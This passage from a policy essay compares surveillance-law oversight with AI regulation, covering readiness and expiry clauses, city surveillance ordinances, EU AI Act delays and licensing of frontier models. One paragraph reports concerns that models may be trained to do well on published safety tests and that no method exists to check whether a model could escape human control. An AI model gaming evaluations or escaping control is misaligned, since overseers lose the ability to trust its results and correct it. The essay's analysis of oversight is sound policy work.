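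Official deadlines have slipped as well. The EU postponed its first high-risk duties by sixteen months, and New York's amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governments in the surveillance cases were usually late in appointing a watchdog or issuing a code, whereas EU legislators gave their own late preparations as the reason to postpone the duties.

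Berman's concern is that promising a review makes an excessive law easier to pass. Similarly, AI developers' promises to give evaluators access could persuade legislators that a binding law is unnecessary. However, Amodei's access pledge came after California had acted and Illinois had required audits, and voluntary evaluators might also help auditors learn what to ask. The evidence is too recent to show whether such promises hinder binding rules or support them.

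### What is different about AI

Surveillance powers belong to the state, which can also arrest and deport people. Supporters of releasing models first can argue that companies have no such authority, that unhappy customers can leave, and that private conduct should be lawful until legislators have a reason to restrict it. Competition may even improve oversight, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, while intelligence agencies have no rivals that pressure them to open their files.

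People who want oversight first can reply that many of those affected are not customers. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software cannot switch to another supplier, and neither can the public if a model causes a disaster. Competition also penalises a company that waits while others release. Supporters of early oversight can add that private companies should be easier to supervise than spy agencies, because a regulator can fine them and judges are less likely to defer to claims of trade secrecy than to claims of national security. The AI Office's new powers to demand access support this argument, if the office uses them.

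AI companies do not operate under a permission that expires, so they can continue as before when legislators deadlock. When Congress could not agree on Section 702, by contrast, the power lapsed. If a state legislature cannot agree on an AI law, nobody has to defend that outcome in a vote. The officials who declassified documents before the 2023 renewal faced a deadline, whereas an AI company can wait until its critics assemble a majority.

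The EU's start dates were a partial exception, because they worked like an expiry date for unregulated use. If legislators had failed to agree on the Omnibus, the first high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, even if the standards were not ready. The result was much like renewing a surveillance power with amendments, as it allowed sixteen more months of use without the duties and added a new ban. Opponents of strict start dates can argue that applying the rules before the standards were ready would have caught out careful companies without making anyone safer. They can also cite the EU's message-scanning law as a warning about permissions that end overnight, since the expiry of a licence for a general AI model could cut off far more people who rely on it.

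AI also changes faster than most surveillance technology. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying measurement, an index of benchmark scores, rose 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was 1.4 times.

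A delay of fixed length therefore covers more change than it used to:

progress during a gap = length of the gap × rate of progress

If progress continued at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the year between Illinois's first transparency reports and its first audits would bring as much progress as almost two years did before. At 1.4 times, it would bring about a year and five months' worth. At the higher rate, the two years between California's framework duty and the Illinois audits would bring nearly four years' worth. Critics of late oversight can conclude that auditors in 2028 will face models very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

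Supporters of waiting can use the same arithmetic against early rules, because a detailed test written today may soon measure the wrong thing. This makes Collingridge's dilemma harder for both sides. Gersen's case for learning between votes assumes that reviewers have time to learn. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, when an evaluator could already have been testing their successors.

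A surveillance auditor can check whether an agent had the required approval, as Fine's staff did with the FBI's letters, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a powerful model might escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that companies may be training models to do well on the published tests. She worries that talk of auditing is "putting the cart before the horse", and thinks evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence.

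Cotra's argument supports letting officials postpone formal audits, but not access or disclosure. A premature audit could also falsely reassure people, as the FISA court's approval of Section 215 orders did. But immature tests are a poor reason to release a model sooner, because if nobody can measure a model's danger, its developer cannot know that it is safe. She wants companies to keep slowing down when safety work requires it, and expects the industry will eventually need shared standards that authorities enforce on every company.

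The Illinois audit is more feasible than this dispute suggests, because it covers compliance. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its framework and secured its models as promised without deciding whether those tests predict disaster. Its weakness, which the FBI audits also showed, is that an organisation can comply fully with an inadequate rule.

Finally, some releases cannot be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off, and the EU's AI Office can have an AI system withdrawn from the market. But once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy. The EU's ban on intimate-image systems allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source.

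The case for requiring oversight before release is strongest for dangerous models with published weights, because an overseer who arrives late can study the harm but cannot recall the copies. However, published weights also let a late evaluator test exactly the model that was released, even if the developer objects. METR, for example, has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, so there was no access agreement for a company to narrow or end.

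## Ways to tie a power to its oversight

In most of the surveillance cases, legislators set a power's dates without knowing when its overseer would be ready. They can avoid this with clauses that make the power depend on the overseer. Some American laws contain such clauses, and several California cities have applied one of them to hundreds of technologies.

### A decision four months late

Suppose a legislature authorises an AI tool that picks out travellers for questioning, and sets the power to expire after 18 months. The government takes nine months to staff the evaluator. The evaluator needs six months of data and three months to write a report, and legislators need four months to debate it and pass a law.

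9 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 22

The power expires at month 18, just as legislators receive the report, but they could not make an informed decision until month 22. They must either let the power lapse or renew it before they have debated the findings. This can happen even if everyone keeps their promises, because the law never allowed enough time.

### Starting when the overseer is ready

A legislature can provide that a power takes effect only once someone certifies that the overseer has members, staff and access to records. People who want oversight in place first favour this clause.

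The Dutch government did something close to this with its intelligence law of 2017, which created a committee, the TIB, to check the use of certain powers in advance. In a letter to parliament, the interior minister moved the law's planned start from 1 January to 1 May 2018 because choosing and vetting the committee's members needed more time (AIVD, *Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017*, 2017). The sections on appointments had already taken effect in September 2017. According to Staatsblad (2018), the official gazette, the members' posts began on 1 April, so they had a month to prepare. But the delay was the minister's choice, as with Britain's encryption power in 2007, and another minister could have gone ahead without the committee.

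The US Congress has made the use of a power legally conditional on its safeguards being ready. Secure Flight is a federal programme that compares airline passengers with terrorist watch lists. A 2005 spending law allowed only test use until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the programme met ten conditions, which covered errors, appeals, security and oversight. The Secretary certified all ten in September 2008. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in January 2009 that the programme had generally not achieved five of them. By April it had achieved nine and had plans to complete the tenth. The outside check therefore showed within four months that the certification was premature.

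A 2008 law barred the Department of Homeland Security from spending money to open a National Applications Office, which would have handled requests for classified satellite images from homeland security and law enforcement agencies, until the Secretary certified that the office complied with the law and the GAO reviewed the certification. GAO's *National Applications Office Certification Review* (2008) found that the department had not fully justified its certification and had left open how police could lawfully use the images. The law required only a review, so the GAO could not have stopped the office by disagreeing. A new Secretary closed the programme in June 2009, according to GAO. Congress had also used a similar clause to bar money three years running for a plan to share immigration records with police and intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov's *DHS information-sharing initiative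 stalls due to privacy concerns* (2009).

In the invented example, a readiness clause moves the first use of the tool from month 0 to month 9, so there is no oversight gap. The clause does not solve the deadline problem, because the evaluator still reports at month 18 and legislators cannot decide until month 22. To solve that, the 18 months would have to run from the day the power starts, which would move the expiry to month 27.

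### Approval before use in American cities

Some American cities require departments to get approval before they use surveillance technology. San Diego passed such an ordinance in August 2022, after it emerged that police were using streetlight cameras that the city had installed to save energy and monitor traffic. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) sets out the steps. The police write a policy for using the tool, present it at community meetings and write a report on its likely effects. A Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to make recommendations, and the city council takes the final vote.

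The ordinance also covered the more than 300 technologies that the city already used, and gave departments a year to get them all approved. Government Technology's *San Diego Officials Surveillance Oversight Law Needs Fixes* reported that only one, the police's new streetlight plan, had been approved. The city could not renew contracts for unreviewed tools, and the police task force on internet crimes against children risked losing grants.

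The council then loosened the law. It voted unanimously to give departments three more years (StateScoop, *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*). In January 2024 it exempted police databases and some security cameras (KPBS, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law*, 2024), as well as city staff on federal task forces (Courthouse News). In July 2026, two months before the new deadline, 24 technologies in about eleven departments were still awaiting review (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2026).

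San Francisco's 2019 ordinance let departments keep using existing technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted on a policy for it. Proposed policies were due that December. Almost six years later, 31 technologies still had no approved policy, including 22 police technologies, according to the Controller's Office in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). The city had approved 53 policies by August 2024. The committee that ran the process had one full-time employee for it and no extra money, and it also blamed the pandemic for the delay.

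San Diego's departments stood to lose contracts and grants from delay, so city officials pressed the council to change the law within about a year. San Francisco's departments lost nothing by waiting, and the backlog lasted. San Francisco also faced pressure for exemptions. In March 2024 its voters let the police try a new technology for a year without a policy, and then keep using it until the Board votes. The district attorney and the sheriff had already exempted 48 technologies between them by certifying that the rules would obstruct their work.

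Both cities also spent reviewers' time on harmless devices. In San Francisco, a counter that anonymously records how many people enter a park goes through the same process as a drone that could recognise faces. San Jose instead sorts uses by risk. Its privacy office can quickly approve low-risk uses, and only high-risk ones go to the city council. San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee for privacy and AI. San Francisco's Board rejected the auditors' call to amend its law along these lines, saying that treating all surveillance technology as risky was fairer and more consistent.

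Departments can also avoid review by deciding that a tool is not surveillance technology. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reported that the police had signed a contract for a product called Flock Nova without the board's knowledge. The board's chair asked for a formal role in deciding which tools the ordinance covers.

Even so, San Diego's law has let the council change its mind. The city must reapprove its technologies every year (Times of San Diego, *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition*, 2025). The council backed the police's licence-plate cameras in December 2025, but on 16 November 2026 it voted 7–0 to break with Flock, the company that supplies them (PANA, *The Flock fight was not a one-off*, 2026). It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlights, though the cameras were still in place (KPBS, *City Council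 withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026). A law that ends a permission should therefore also say who switches off the equipment, and when.

### When the overseer stops working

A suspension clause would halt a power whenever its overseer has too few members to act. People who want oversight in place before a power is used would welcome it, since a readiness clause protects people only on the power's first day. None of the American, British, Australian or EU surveillance laws with expiry dates described so far suspends a power in this way.

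San Diego shows why it might help to suspend a power while its oversight board cannot meet. Four of the nine members of the city's board left between February and June 2024, one seat was already empty, and the board could no longer meet. The mayor, who had criticised the ordinance, had put forward no replacements that year. According to KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024), his office had received twelve applications in a year and interviewed three candidates in six months. The office said the seats had strict requirements and few suitable applicants. Meanwhile the police took a plan to loosen the rules on placing cameras to a council committee without the board's advice. If the vacancies had suspended the use of streetlight cameras, which the mayor supported, he would have had a strong reason to interview faster.

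A commissioner must review British police decisions to keep the fingerprints and DNA of people the police consider a national security risk. The post was empty from August 2024 to July 2025, but the police could lawfully keep the material until a commissioner reviewed it. About 550 cases were waiting when the interim commissioner, Francesca Whitelaw, started work. Whitelaw (2026) reports in *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* that she had reviewed 136 by the end of October, and that new cases had raised the backlog to 677. She approved 115 of the 136, challenged 17 and ordered deletion in four.

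If she had ordered deletion at the same rate across the 677 remaining cases, about 20 people whose cases were delayed by the vacancy would have had their records deleted. But she approved 85 per cent of the decisions she reviewed, so a clause that deleted every unreviewed record would have destroyed many records that the police had good reason to keep. A milder clause could freeze the records, so that police could store them but not search them until a commissioner had reviewed them.

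Legislators get much the same effect when they require an overseer's approval before each use, because agencies cannot use the power if the overseeing committee cannot meet to approve it. A later Dutch bill would let deputy members stand in for absent members of the TIB, according to its notes on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

### Dates that leave enough time

Legislators can count the expiry date from the overseer's first working day. In the example, the overseer starts work in month 9, so an 18-month limit expires in month 27, with five months to spare. Supporters of early authorisation should like this clause, because the agency gets the tool immediately and legislators still learn from its use. For the people being watched, the drawbacks are nine months of unchecked use and a power that lasts 27 months instead of 18.

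A clause that ends a power a set time after its overseer starts work sets no end date if the overseer never starts. Britain's 2014 emergency powers would have had no expiry date under such a clause, because the promised privacy board never met. The law therefore also needs a fixed final date. For example, the power could expire 18 months after the overseer starts or 30 months after the vote, whichever comes first.

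A due date for the review is more familiar. It should fall early enough for legislators to act on the report before the power expires, as Gersen's argument about learning requires. Britain's 2014 law left twenty months between the review and the expiry, while the EU's 2026 scanning law leaves about nine weeks. In the example, the report would be due at month 14. An evaluator who starts at month 9 then has five months, enough to collect two months of data and spend three writing. Legislators get the report on time, but with a third of the intended six months of data. To collect all six, the evaluator would have to start by month 5, so ministers can also work out from the due date how long they have to make the appointment.

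Limiting the length of clean extensions would stop legislators from renewing a power unchanged for years. This fits Lauenroth's view that expiry dates should make legislators decide. Of the ten clean extensions Congress passed for the Patriot Act powers and Section 702, a four-month limit would have blocked only those of 2010, May 2011 and 2012. The limit would need to cover the total length of consecutive extensions, or legislators could avoid it by passing several short ones in a row.

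This clause would be the easiest to evade. A legislature can usually override its own earlier law, and members could add a trivial amendment so that an extension no longer counts as clean. The clause would work better as a rule of debate that lets any member object unless the bill answers each recommendation in the latest review. In the example, a four-month extension keeps the power in force until month 22, exactly when legislators are ready, and any further delay would end the power.

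### Records and scale

Guaranteeing evaluators access to records requires few resources and is compatible with every view on whether oversight must come before the power, including the view that powers should be permanent. If the agency must log each use from month 0, an evaluator who starts at month 9 already has more than six months of data. The report is then ready at month 12, and legislators are ready to decide at month 16, two months before the power expires. This is the only clause that shortens the evaluation without reducing the evidence, but it works only if the logs are complete and contain what the evaluator needs.

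A law can list the figures an agency must report, and suspend its permission to use a technology if it fails to supply them. A legal right to records does not guarantee that an oversight body will receive them. In May 2021 a committee of Oakland's city council ordered the police to give the city's privacy commission reports and audits on licence-plate readers. By August the police had still not produced everything, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). San Francisco's fire department met its duty to report on drones by stating that "The technology has been used according to policy". San Jose's privacy office checks police access logs itself, and the city publishes how many of its gunshot detectors' alerts were correct, which in 2023 was 172 of 270. San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts their system had produced.

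A cap on scale limits how widely an agency can use a tool until someone publishes the results. The rule that kept Secure Flight to testing was one such cap. Britain did the opposite in January 2026, when ministers announced a fivefold increase in facial recognition vans during a consultation on the rules for them. A cap reduces the harm from a late decision, though it does not change any dates in the example. If officers would otherwise screen 3,000 travellers a month, a cap of 300 a month means they screen 5,400 by month 18 instead of 54,000.

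The cap also reduces the evidence about how often the tool makes errors. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent checks, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Six months at full scale gives 18,000 checks, which could show that the tool makes fewer than one error in 6,000. Under the cap there are 1,800 checks, which could show only that it makes fewer than one in 600. The law has to state the cap as a number, because an agency can call its ordinary use a test.

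### The clauses compared

| Clause | First use | Report | Decision possible | Expiry | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 | 22 | 18 | The agency if the power lapses, people watched if legislators renew it without debate |
| Start when the evaluator is ready | 9 | 18 | 22 | 18 | The agency, which waits and may then lose the tool |
| The same, with 18 months from the start | 9 | 18 | 22 | 27 | The agency, which waits nine months |
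| Expiry from the evaluator's first day | 0 | 18 | 22 | 27 | People watched, for nine unchecked months |
| Review due four months before expiry | 0 | 14 | 18 | 18 | Legislators, who get less evidence |
| Records kept from month 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 18 | The agency, which pays for the records |
| Clean extension of up to four months | 0 | 18 | 22 | 22 | People watched, for four more months |
| Cap on scale | 0 | 18 | 22 | 18 | The agency, which gets less use from the tool |

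A suspension clause makes a difference only if the evaluator loses members. If a vacancy stopped the evaluator's work from month 12 to month 15 after the vote, the report would slip to month 21 and the decision to month 25, with or without the clause. The clause would stop the tool for those three months, so the vacancy would disrupt the agency's work as well as the evaluator's.

Combinations work better than single clauses. For an urgent power, I would choose records from the first day and a cap on scale. With both, the agency gets the tool at once, officers screen 3,600 people before the report instead of 36,000, and legislators can decide two months before expiry. If the power can wait, starting it when the evaluator is ready gives stronger protection, as long as the expiry date moves with the start date.

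### Empty seats, false certificates and emergencies

Under a readiness or suspension clause, a government that inherits a surveillance programme it dislikes could end it without a vote by leaving the overseer's seats empty. Critics of the programme might welcome that, but a later government could end a power they value in the same way.

Under San Diego's charter, the council fills any seat the mayor leaves empty for more than 45 days. The council used this rule in July 2024, about two weeks after KPBS reported the vacancies, to appoint three members and reappoint two, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council fills seats on Privacy Advisory Board* (2024). But the seats had been empty for much longer than 45 days, so a backup appointer also needs a deadline. This remedy is weaker where one party controls both the executive and the legislature. In that case, a law could pass the oversight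 work to a standing court or auditor until the seats are full.

A government that wants a power is tempted to certify an overseer that exists only on paper. Secure Flight's ten certified conditions show how easily this can happen, even without bad faith. Someone who does not run the programme should therefore sign the certificate. The conditions should also be facts that an outsider can check, for example that the overseer's members have taken office, its staff can log in to the agency's system, and it has completed one inspection.

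Emergencies call for an exception, but it is hard to keep short. San Francisco lets departments use unapproved technology when someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must stop using it within seven days and report to the Board within 60 days. The city's auditors found six police reports, two of which were late, by 8 and 45 days. The city had assigned nobody to check.

San Diego's police used their emergency exception in July 2024 to put 14 cameras in the Hillcrest neighbourhood before its Pride festival, citing a 73 per cent rise in reported hate crimes and recent pellet-gun attacks on gay bars. The danger was real, but the festival happens every year, and an exception that covers a planned event can replace the normal process. A stricter rule would end each emergency use after seven days, forbid a second one for the same threat, and require the agency to keep every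 record for the overseer.

### Releasing frontier AI models

Legislators can attach all of these clauses to AI tools that public agencies use. But most countries do not require permission to release frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Several of the clauses would therefore first need a licensing step, in which officials approve a model or its developer before release.

| Clause | Needs a licence? | What it would mean for a frontier model |
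|---|---|---|
| Start when the evaluator is ready | Yes | No release until the evaluator has staff and access |
| Suspension | Yes | The developer stops offering the model while the evaluator cannot work |
| Expiry from the evaluator's first day | Yes | The licence ends unless officials renew it |
| Limit on clean extensions | Yes | Officials cannot keep renewing a licence without new test results |
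| Review before a set date | No | An evaluator reports by a date fixed in law |
| Access to records | No | The developer keeps test results and incident logs and must hand them over |
| Cap on scale | Not necessarily | A law limits users, or bars publishing the weights, until results are public |

Legislators who do not want licensing can therefore use the last three. The EU already does so in part, since its AI Office can order access to some companies' systems. A cap on scale could work like a speed limit, which is enforced with fines rather than by approving each journey.

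The timetable is harder to fit to frontier models than to border software. In the example, thirteen months pass between the evaluator's first day of work and the legislators' decision, and in 2026 METR did not publish its view of Anthropic's mid-July models until November. If each model had its own licence, the developer could replace the model before the licence expired or came up for renewal. Legislators could instead license the developer and require the same tests for each new model. They could also let the evaluator start testing each model before its release.

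Licensing could also produce backlogs like those in the cities. San Diego tried to review more than 300 technologies at once and then exempted some of the most intrusive. A licensing law limited to a few developers, perhaps by a revenue threshold like Illinois's, would give an evaluator a manageable number of cases. Delays would hurt the developer and its customers, and rivals abroad could release models in the meantime, so companies would press for exemptions as San Diego's departments did. An underfunded evaluator would also let a government hold back a company it disliked. A deadline for each decision would help if missing it sent the case to another evaluator instead of automatically approving the model.

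Developers would also need an emergency exception, mainly to repair models already in use. If a company finds that its model helps people make a weapon, it should be able to release a fix that day and give the evaluator the records afterwards.

Suspending an authorisation or letting it expire cannot recall a model once the developer has published its weights. For such models, the useful clauses apply before publication. One requires the evaluator to be ready, and the other keeps the model on the developer's own computers until the results are public.
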